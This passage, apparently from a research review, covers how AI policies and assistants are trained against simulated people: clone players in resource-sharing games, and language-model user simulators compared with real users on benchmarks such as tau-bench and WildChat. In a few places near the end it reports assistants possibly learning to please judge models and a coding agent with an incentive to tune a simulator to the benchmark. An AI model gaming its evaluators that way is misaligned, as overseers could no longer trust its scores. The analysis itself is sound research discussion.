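| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Players could return only whole units, so a player offered less than 1 unit could not take part. The rule therefore excludes a free rider until the pool has recovered to about 169 units, then readmits them with an offer large enough to be worth returning. With lower exponents, the rule readmitted players earlier, but its offers were too small to bring them back into the economy.

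In a second experiment, again with 40 groups for each condition, the simple rule and the agent both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and did not differ significantly from each other. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either of the other two. The clones had predicted its success, although it was not in their training data. This was a real but fairly easy test of the simulator, because every offer under the simple rule lies between equal and proportional, and the recorded games covered that range.

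### Refitting the clones

The experiments produced data on how people behave under the agent and the simple rule. Koster and colleagues added 453 groups to the original records, fitted new clones to all 990 games, and trained a second agent on those clones. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per condition, groups earned more under the second agent than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal.

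Refitting to the new data may have helped the second agent out-earn the simple rule, which the first agent had only matched, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from those of other changes. The third experiment had twice as many groups, so it could detect a smaller difference. The statistics imply that a group with the second agent out-earned a group with the simple rule about 61% of the time, an advantage that an experiment with 40 groups could easily miss. The researchers also used larger networks and eight clones instead of four, and they did not compare the two agents directly.

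Players clearly preferred the simple rule, although it earned them less. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and more of them wanted to play with it again. The instructions may have contributed, because they explained how the simple rule worked but described only the agent's aim, which was to make as much money as possible for everyone. Giving both groups of players equally vague instructions, or finding a way to explain the agent's policy, would have made the comparison fairer.

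### Three games in a row, and a forecast of 271 rounds

A policy that works on beginners may fail once people understand it, so the fourth experiment had 80 new groups play three games in a row. Half played with the second agent and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players under the proportional rule also read that everyone could keep 29% of each offer without shrinking the pool.

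By the same conversion as before, a group with the agent earned more than one under the proportional rule about 64% of the time in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Surplus rose over the three games with the agent and fell under the proportional rule. Practice alone would not explain these opposite trends, so people probably adapted to how each policy treated them. The experiment did not include the simple rule, whose results might also have improved with familiarity.

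These groups played about 80 rounds in total, which is still short compared with the simulator's predictions. In the preprint's 512 simulated games, which were capped at 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds with the first agent, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. Real games of 40 rounds are too short to test the first two forecasts. The clones had also learned only from games of that length, so most of the forecast depends on how they behave in later rounds, which no recorded player had reached.

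The 40-round results suggest that the forecast may have been too optimistic. The simulated lengths varied about as much as their average (271 ± 251 rounds for the agent), as expected if the risk of collapse were roughly the same in every round. At that constant risk, about 86% of the agent's games should have survived 40 rounds, but only 65% did. The predicted and actual figures were 68% and 60% for the proportional rule, and 29% and 5% for the equal rule. This check is rough because the true risk may change during a game, but survival was lower than predicted in all three cases.

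### Letting people vote on the rule

The researchers chose to maximise total surplus. In an earlier study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to win votes instead. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the agent divided it among them. If the agent divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for every coin contributed, so contributions tend to decline.

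Players played ten rounds under each of two policies, then voted on which one they wanted to play under again. The simulation therefore needed a model of voting as well as clones. In this model, the more a policy had paid out relative to a simulated player's endowment, the more likely that player was to vote for it.

The agent won 66.2% of votes against equal division and 60.8% against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with interest. Against a "liberal egalitarian" rule, which pays each player according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, it won 54.5%. When wealth was most unequal, it had no reliable advantage over this rule. The policy it learned resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

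The researchers also tested whether the agent needed human data. They trained a second agent the same way on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. In games with 736 new people, 57.2% voted for the first agent, which had been trained on clones of human players. The second agent paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who form a majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. With equal endowments, the two agents did about equally well. Human data therefore mattered most when a wrong assumption about one player could greatly reduce the whole group's earnings.

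That comparison does not rule out training on simulated players built without human data. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) used such players, who changed their contributions during the game to increase their own earnings. The agent learned from the total outcome over ten of these changes, so its training took the players' adaptation into account. In a similar game with 236 groups of people, average earnings were higher under the agent than under four simple rules, including equal and proportional division.

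The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of groups, because a program making random choices replaced anyone who dropped out. The researchers removed these choices, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them. The study also did not compare its agent with one trained on clones. It suggests that a model of how people learn can produce a better policy than a rule of thumb, while the vote suggests that a model of how people actually behave can produce an even better one.

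### Seven cycles of refitting

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in the review *Deep mechanism design*, describe a paradox in this approach. Training a good policy requires a good model of how people behave under it, but researchers can only record that behaviour once they have the policy. To address this, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, started with an untrained policy in the redistribution game and alternated between modelling people's behaviour and training the policy.

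1. *Collect.* New groups played two games under the current policy and voted for the one they preferred. The policy was the same in both, so any difference came from how people happened to play.
2. *Refit.* The researchers fitted models of contributions and votes to all the data so far.
3. *Retrain.* They trained the policy to win simulated votes against copies of itself.

The researchers stopped training after 2,000 updates in each of the first six cycles and after 10,000 in the last. Shorter cycles require more groups of people, but they limit extrapolation error by keeping the policy closer to the behaviour the models had learned from.

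The models did go out of date. On data from the fourth cycle, the second cycle's contribution model had an error 23.3% higher than the fourth model's, and the third model's error was 13.8% higher. Balaguer and colleagues take this as a sign that people's behaviour changed with the policy. Some of the difference must have another cause, because the fourth model was a larger network and its training data included the games used for the comparison. A cleaner test would fit models of equal size to equal amounts of data from each cycle and evaluate them on games excluded from all their training data.

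After seven cycles, the policy won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, almost the same share as the earlier agent. This result narrowly missed statistical significance. The policy needed 1,242 recorded games, about a quarter as many as the earlier agent. The two policies also looked similar, which suggests that repeated refitting can replace much of the initial data and the researchers' ideas about which rules to try.

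The whole study cost about $40,000. Refitting exposes real people to every unfinished policy, so Balaguer and colleagues say their method is suitable only where such exploration is safe. Elsewhere, they suggest starting from a policy trained on simulated data.

### When a rough simulator was enough

McKee and colleagues used a much simpler simulator. Their agent recommended changes to the links between 16 players, who decided in each of 15 rounds whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost a player 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, while defecting cost nothing.

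The simulated players were hand-written equations with a few numbers fitted to human data. After the first round, a simulated player *i* cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*n* + *β*₃*r* + *θ*ᵢ))),

where *s* is the number of neighbours, *n* the number who cooperate, *r* the proportion who cooperate, and *θ*ᵢ the player's general willingness. Four fixed probabilities determine whether players accept recommendations to make or break links with cooperators or defectors. These players have no memory of earlier rounds, never plan ahead and never try to influence the agent.

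The policy still increased cooperation when used with people. Across all conditions, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round, the rate had fallen to 42.8% in fixed networks, 57.0% with random recommendations and 61.2% with a rule that clustered cooperators together. With the agent, it had risen to 77.7%.

The clustering rule separates cooperators from defectors, but the agent recommended some links between them early in the game and protected cooperators more later. It almost always recommended breaking links between two defectors. Defectors therefore ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. Defectors earned more on average than cooperators, so a wish for higher earnings cannot fully explain why cooperation spread.

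McKee and colleagues condensed this policy into a table of probabilities that depended only on the two players' latest choices and the round number. The chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link, for example, rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 further groups, the table worked about as well as the agent. The researchers also tested whether the number of links alone was responsible. Cooperation declined under a policy that created about as many links as the agent did but ignored players' choices, and it declined steeply under one that created as many links as possible.

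The success of the table helps to explain why a rough simulator was enough. The agent needed to learn only that people cooperate more among cooperators and that they accept enough of its recommendations, not to predict each choice exactly. A simulator that got the size of these effects slightly wrong would probably have led to a similar policy. In the redistribution study, by contrast, the policy depended on how the richest player would react to receiving little, and the simulated self-interested players got that reaction wrong.

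The equations were also based on suitable data, from games played without the trained agent. Some of these games had random recommendations, so chance helped to determine who had which neighbours. Such data give a better idea of how a person would respond to a new neighbour than records from a network where cooperators had sought each other out. With only 15 rounds, small errors had little time to accumulate.

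Thirty training runs with different starting values produced similar policies, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. But all thirty used the same simulated players, so they could all have had the same flaw. Only the games with people ruled out a serious flaw. McKee and colleagues did not compare agents trained on better or worse simulators, so it is unknown how inaccurate a simulator could be before the policy failed.

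### Why these policies transferred, and where they might not

Several features made these games easier to simulate than most real-life situations. A player makes one kind of choice per round, and the rules state what it costs and earns. The clones in the pool game received nearly everything a player needed to know. Players were strangers, so earlier relationships didn't influence their choices. The researchers could also record how the same kind of player reacted to many different allocation rules.

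No experiment has varied these features one at a time. Researchers could easily measure how much the variety in the data contributed by fitting clones only to games played under the equal rule, training an agent on those clones, and testing how much worse it did with people.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, studied how far models of players remain useful when the rules change. They used language models to simulate players from descriptions of earlier participants' behaviour. Within one family of games, such as public-goods games with and without punishment, the best descriptions also improved predictions for new people under new rules. Descriptions drawn from a different family gave uneven results, and sometimes made predictions worse than using no description. The study did not train an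 agent, but it suggests that an agent's success in one sharing game is weak evidence that it would succeed in bargaining, and weaker evidence that it would succeed in daily life.

The preprint of the pool study varied the maximum pool size and the growth rate, and the agent performed well when either increased. But only clones played these games, and they had not been trained on the new settings either. Larger groups have also been tested only in simulation. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, extended the pool game to networks where each person belongs to several overlapping pools. Cooperation collapsed under equal division and stayed at about 50% under proportional division, while their agent raised it to nearly 100% with less than half the inequality. They too could replace the agent with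 a simpler rule, which accounts for how many neighbours a person has. But their simulated players follow a formula from evolutionary game theory that is not based on human data, and the policy has not been tested with real groups.

The human evidence comes from a narrow population. Participants in the pool game were online workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, and the researchers did not collect their ages or other characteristics. McKee and colleagues admitted only people who correctly answered three questions about the rules, which about three quarters of those who tried did, but a public policy would also have to work for the rest.

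Large groups can also change suddenly, in ways that clones fitted to their earlier behaviour would not predict. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which became worth having once enough other people owned one.

People might also try to exploit the policy. The simple rule in the pool game is vulnerable because it ignores who returned what when the pool is full. If three players each return 42 of their 50 units, a fourth who knows the rule can return just 17, because the total of 143 units grows to slightly more than 200 and fills the pool. Everyone is then offered another 50, but the fourth player has kept 33 units and the others only 8 each. Players had read a general description of this rule and inequality still stayed low, so few can have exploited it much. However, they did not have the formula, and they played a single game for a small bonus.

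The agent's policy could have similar weaknesses that are harder to find. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a participant trained to disrupt such a policy might succeed. People who know that their choices will become training data could also change their behaviour to influence the next version. None of these experiments gave players enough time, information or money to make either worth attempting.

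## Language models as simulated users, compared with real people

Players in these group games made one kind of choice per round, so a small network fitted to a few hundred games could imitate them. Someone talking to an assistant can write anything, so developers use language models as simulated users, either prompting a general model to play the user or fine-tuning one on what real users wrote. In 2026 several teams compared such simulators with people, and one team also had people judge the assistants it had trained with each kind of simulator.

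### The same customer-service tasks for people and simulators

τ-bench is a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. An agent talks to a customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings or orders. A program then checks whether the database ended up as it should. Normally a language model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers instead. Three people attempted each task and then rated the agent. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

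The researchers summarise each simulator's likeness to people in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these concern behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how the customer seeks clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each averages several simple measurements, such as the percentage of messages that contain "please" or "thanks". If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

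100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*).

The score is 100 if the two are equal and 67 if one is twice the other. The fifth score is 100 × (1 − ECE), where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

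| Score | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
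| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, was among the worst. Outside the GPT family, general ability was a poor predictor of how well a model simulated users. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2, while the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

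The largest gap is in style. About 29% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

Simulated customers also tend to give their information all at once. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed only those and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8B included an average of 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers in each message, compared with 2.6 for people.

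Simulated users can express uncertainty less often or more often than real people. People expressed it in 7.3% of their messages, UserLM-8B in 3.0% and GPT-4o in 14.6%. UserLM-8B also used phrases such as "definitely" ten times as often as people did. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty even when its instructions left nothing unclear.

When something goes wrong, people complain or bluntly repeat themselves, while simulators tend to apologise and suggest something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures include messages that didn't follow a mistake by the agent, so they are better evidence of a general difference in behaviour than of different reactions to errors.

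Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. An agent trained on these simulated customers would get little practice at drawing out missing information or calming people down.

Simulators also rate agents more generously than people do. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's, a gap of over half the length of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, though slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check agreed poorly with people too, who considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had counted as failures. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a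 customer can easily miss that the agent has changed the wrong order. But an agent trained only on the automatic check would learn something quite different from how to satisfy customers.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these differences by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The result shows that correcting one trait can easily distort another, though one prompt tested on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

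The index has two weaknesses. It compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. If half of all customers were polite in 30% of their messages and the other half never were, a simulator whose customers were all polite in 15% would get a perfect score for politeness without matching either group. The index also gives rare behaviour a lot of weight. People on those 50 tasks asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages. A simulator that never did so would score 0 for this behaviour, and one that did so in 1% of its messages would score 89. Small differences in the index therefore mean little, but the 17-point gap between the best simulator and people is hard to dismiss.

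The human side of the comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the participants were playing customers from a script and had no air purifier to return. Real customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient.

### Which people a simulator resembles

A simulator may also represent some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shopping tasks to participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups and GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

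| Participants | Calibration error, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited only Black speakers of that dialect and only white speakers for the other American group, so language may not be the only cause. A company that tested its agent only on the simulator would overestimate how well it serves some customers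 and would not see the disparity.

The size of the calibration errors is uncertain because each task was simulated only five times. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, which the researchers take as evidence that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard. But if the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked, whether the customer was simulated or real. This problem affects every group equally, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

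Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With real people, the figures were 24% and 62%. Misunderstandings and half-followed instructions are normal when dealing with people, and an agent that could recover from them would be more useful, but simulation draws developers' attention to the agent's own mistakes instead.

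### The variety of behaviour in coding and writing

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) developed a measure that accounts for variety in user behaviour. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with a new assistant.

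Another language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and whether they explained the background at once or bit by bit. The researchers converted these descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Let *P*(*c*) be the proportion of real users in cluster *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the proportion of simulated ones. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log[*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)] is large if the simulator lacks behaviour common among people. KL(*Q*‖*P*) is large if the simulator often behaves in ways that people rarely do. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* covers both failures by averaging the KL divergences of *P* and *Q* from the midpoint between them, and is zero if the two distributions are identical.

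| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |

In coding, even the best simulators differed from real users about nine times as much as another group of real users did. In writing, they differed about twenty times as much. Larger models were not reliably better, as the two Llama models show. Most simulators behaved much like one another, but combining two with different habits matched real users more closely than either did alone. This suggests that developers who now train an agent on a single simulator could easily improve their training by combining simulators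 that behave differently.

The clusters seem to reflect real differences in behaviour. When 15 people saw three descriptions of behaviour, two from the same cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The absolute distances between real and simulated users are less certain, because the real users were talking to OpenAI's models and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and part of the divergence may reflect that difference. The ranking of the simulators is more reliable, since they all talked to the same assistant.

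### One assistant trained on different users

None of these measures shows whether an unrealistic simulator produces a bad assistant. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users but the same learning algorithm and scoring. Each practice conversation lasted up to five exchanges, and then two other language models, given the simulated user's goal, scored it.

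The four main simulators were all versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The first simulated a user from written instructions alone. The second started with a real user's opening message and simulated the rest of the user's messages. The third did the same with a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on about 269,000 WildChat conversations and also started it from real opening messages.

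They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, with other language models judging the replies. They also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained on, including a second fine-tuned simulator that was based on later conversations and not used in training any assistant.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench win rate against the untrained assistant | Score with the first role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | Score with the second fine-tuned simulator |
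|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real opening | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real opening and personality | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look almost equally good when the first role-player acts as the user, and their differences become clear only when another simulator takes its place. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did best with every simulator, including those it hadn't been trained with, while the others did worse when the user was less cooperative. Its lead over the assistant trained on the second role-player also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on.

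Then 283 people tried the assistants on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement, on topics they chose themselves. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. The assistant trained on the first role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training produced no detectable improvement. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% with the one trained on the role-player.

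This is the clearest evidence so far that the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant serves people, but the two simulators differed in more than fine-tuning. The first role-player invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator used real ones. Suh and colleagues did not test the other two role-players' assistants on people, but on WildBench the fine-tuned simulator's assistant beat those assistants in 60.0% and 58.5% of comparisons. This suggests that real opening messages account for only part of its advantage.

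The study with people also tested single replies more than whole conversations. Each time a participant chose between the two assistants' replies, the conversation continued from the preferred one, so both assistants shared a history that neither had produced alone. If one assistant tended to make conversations go wrong, the other's replies would often have corrected the problem.

The benefit depended on the kind of task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria in creative writing than the one trained with the first role-player, and 10.2 more in editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where the quality of an answer depends less on what the particular user wants.

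### Larger simulators, and what a swap can miss

Using a more capable role-player made little difference. Suh and colleagues replaced the third role-player with newer Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistants trained with them won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, close to the original 61.3%. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the 32-billion model beat the one trained with the 14-billion model 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so any benefit from size was small.

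Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator did help. The win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. This may be because a larger model fine-tuned on real messages captures more of how people write, while a larger role-player only writes more fluently.

In customer-service training, the effect of the simulator's size can be hard to predict. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with two versions of the same open model as the simulated customer, one with 20 billion parameters and the other with 120 billion. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. Each version had only one training run, so the experiment cannot show which is better to train with, but it suggests that agents adapt to the quirks of one simulator.

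Testing an agent on unfamiliar simulators is therefore a sensible precaution that can expose a bad assistant, and Suh and colleagues propose it as a cheap substitute for testing on people. But a good result may not carry over to people. In their study, the assistant trained with the first role-player gained 12 points over the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people had no preference between the two assistants. The test changed the simulated user but kept the language models that scored the conversations, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what those models score highly.

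### The puzzle of UserLM-8B

UserLM-8B also learned from the user's side of WildChat, and Suh and colleagues followed its recipe for their own simulator. They found that their simulator was better for training an assistant than a larger Qwen2.5 model role-playing the user. It is therefore surprising that UserLM-8B scores only 62.0 on Zhou's index, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scores 69.5.

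Model size does not explain the difference. The simulator in the main experiment had 14 billion parameters and UserLM-8B has 8 billion, but a 7-billion-parameter version of the main simulator trained an assistant almost as good as the one trained with the 14-billion version.

The task probably explains much of it. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow a script that specifies who they are, what they ordered and what they will accept instead. UserLM-8B learned from open-ended conversations, in which the user had only a general aim. Zhou and colleagues found that the model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator like theirs would struggle with the long instructions in τ-bench.

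*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) provides evidence for this on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 61% of conversations with people but only 22% with UserLM-8B. UserLM-8B caused 75% of the failures in its conversations, while people caused 21% of the failures in theirs. After removing failures caused by the user or by faults in the benchmark, the agent's success rate was 75% with people, 70% with UserLM-8B, and 53% with a plain Llama model of the same size playing the user. So when UserLM-8B plays the user correctly, it may be about as demanding as a real customer. But that comparison covers only about 31% of its conversations, and those could be the easy ones. Deciding who caused a failure also takes judgement. Seshadri and colleagues blamed human users far more often, though they used a different agent and different tasks.

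A confused simulated user disrupts training more in customer service than in writing tasks. If a simulated customer gives the wrong order number, the agent fails whatever it does, so the reward doesn't reflect its behaviour. Roughly 58% of conversations with UserLM-8B would end in such a failure. In a writing task, the assistant can still answer an odd request well or badly.

The results of Mehri and colleagues fit this explanation. Of 24 simulators, UserLM-8B was the closest to real users in writing but only seventh in coding, where Suh and colleagues also found no significant benefit from fine-tuning. Some of its success in writing may be because its training data and the test both came from WildChat. HumanLM-opinion's results varied even more, as it came last of 31 on Zhou's index, with 46.9, but practically tied for first in coding. A simulator's quality therefore has to be judged for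 a particular task.

The studies also differ in that Zhou's index measures resemblance to people, while Suh and colleagues measure usefulness for training. A simulated user can do well on one measure and badly on the other, even on the same task. A simulated customer who says "please" too often is unrealistic, but an agent may learn the same policy from a polite customer as from a rude one. A simulated customer who never withholds information could match people on most measures and still teach the agent not to ask questions. The studies have not trained customer-service agents on both UserLM-8B and a role-player with a high index and then tested those agents on people. UserLM-8B would probably produce the worse agents in such a test because it so often loses track of its role, and that result would make the two sets of findings compatible.

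### Simulated users in current training systems

The training framework UserRL (Qian et al., 2025) has become a common starting point. An agent practises tasks such as planning a trip or persuading someone, in environments where a language model simulates the user. The agent's reward can include credit for partial progress during a conversation. The simulated user stays fixed throughout training.

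One way to improve on this is to train a better simulated user first. In *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter simulator on 21.2 million examples from human conversations. They then had a language model analyse 2,155 conversations whose users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. It identified 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a question. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. They rewarded the simulator for behaving in these ways at suitable moments.

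Phan and colleagues then froze their simulator and trained an agent on it, following UserRL. Across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulators, the agent's average score was 29.5, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. It rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also turned the simulator's private thoughts into hints for the agent during training. The advantage over GPT-5.5 held for each of the nine simulators. But Phan and colleagues did not test the agents on people, and in earlier work by Suh and colleagues, a much larger gain across simulators disappeared with real users.

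Phan and colleagues also report a wider gap in difficulty than Zhou and colleagues did. A GPT-5.5 agent completed between 82.4% and 84.4% of τ-bench tasks with three leading models as the customer, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou and colleagues recorded the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If this is the same measurement, some of the extra gap comes from comparing a newer agent with an older one.

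*EAU*, published in October 2026, changes the simulator while the learning agent is being trained. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 5, regularly reads the training logs and looks for problems, such as a simulated user that gives away the answer or a learning agent that almost never earns a reward. It can then rewrite the simulated user's instructions, add rewards for intermediate steps or adjust the learning settings, either during a run or before the next one. Each of the simulated user's replies comes from explicit rules, which the coding agent can edit, with probability *ε*, and otherwise from a language model.

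The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent. PPO is the standard learning algorithm that EAU builds on, and InfoPO is another recent method that gives the agent more detailed feedback. ColBench tests whether an agent can find out what the user wants by talking with them.

| Training method | Average in UserRL's environments | Success on ColBench | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
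| PPO | 0.522 | 0.200 | 0.462 |
| UserRL | 0.509 | 0.342 | 0.486 |
| InfoPO | 0.559 | 0.439 | 0.545 |
| EAU | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.627 |

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from changing the simulated user. When the researchers changed only the simulated user, from a language model to an equal mixture of rules and language model, ColBench success rose from 0.200 to 0.213. That difference is well within the variation between evaluations, so most of the rise to 0.600 must have come from other changes or from several changes combined. EAU also made up to five attempts at training, and the researchers did not match total computation across methods.

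Revising the simulator during training can remove obvious faults, such as leaked answers. But EAU's coding agent sees only training records, not conversations with people, so it has an incentive to make the simulated user a better teacher for the benchmark and no way to check whether that user still resembles a real person. The final tests also used a simulated user, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers warn against treating such scores as evidence of reliable behaviour with real people. Adding a sample of fresh human conversations at each revision would allow the simulator to be checked against real people, at some cost.

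### Records of older assistants, and conversations that end

A simulator fine-tuned on human conversations learns how people behaved with the assistants they were using at the time. Suh and colleagues trained their main simulator on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. People who expect an assistant to lose track of the conversation may keep their requests short, repeat themselves or give up early. A simulator trained on their messages will do the same, even with an assistant that doesn't have this weakness.

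Extrapolation error makes the problem worse during training, because the assistant keeps changing and leads conversations away from anything in the records. Suh and colleagues partly addressed the age of the records with a second fine-tuned simulator, trained mostly on conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Their best assistant was still the best with this simulator, so its lead did not depend on one generation of chatbots. This result provides little evidence of how people would respond to an assistant much better than any in the records.

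Suh and colleagues suggest two remedies that are also used with other simulators. One is to keep simulated conversations short, here by starting them partway through real ones, although an assistant trained this way may not learn to ask questions whose answers become useful later. The other is to retrain the simulator occasionally on new conversations with the improved assistant.

Neither remedy covers changes that take longer than a conversation. In all these studies, the simulated user starts afresh each time, and the human participants attempted a few tasks at most. A simulator can learn from records of separate conversations that people become impatient after three bad answers, but not that someone who has used an assistant for six months trusts it more, checks it less or has grown tired of its style. An assistant could win every comparison by writing good drafts while its regular users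 gradually lose practice at writing. None of the measures described here would detect that loss, and training on these simulators would not reward the assistant for preventing it.

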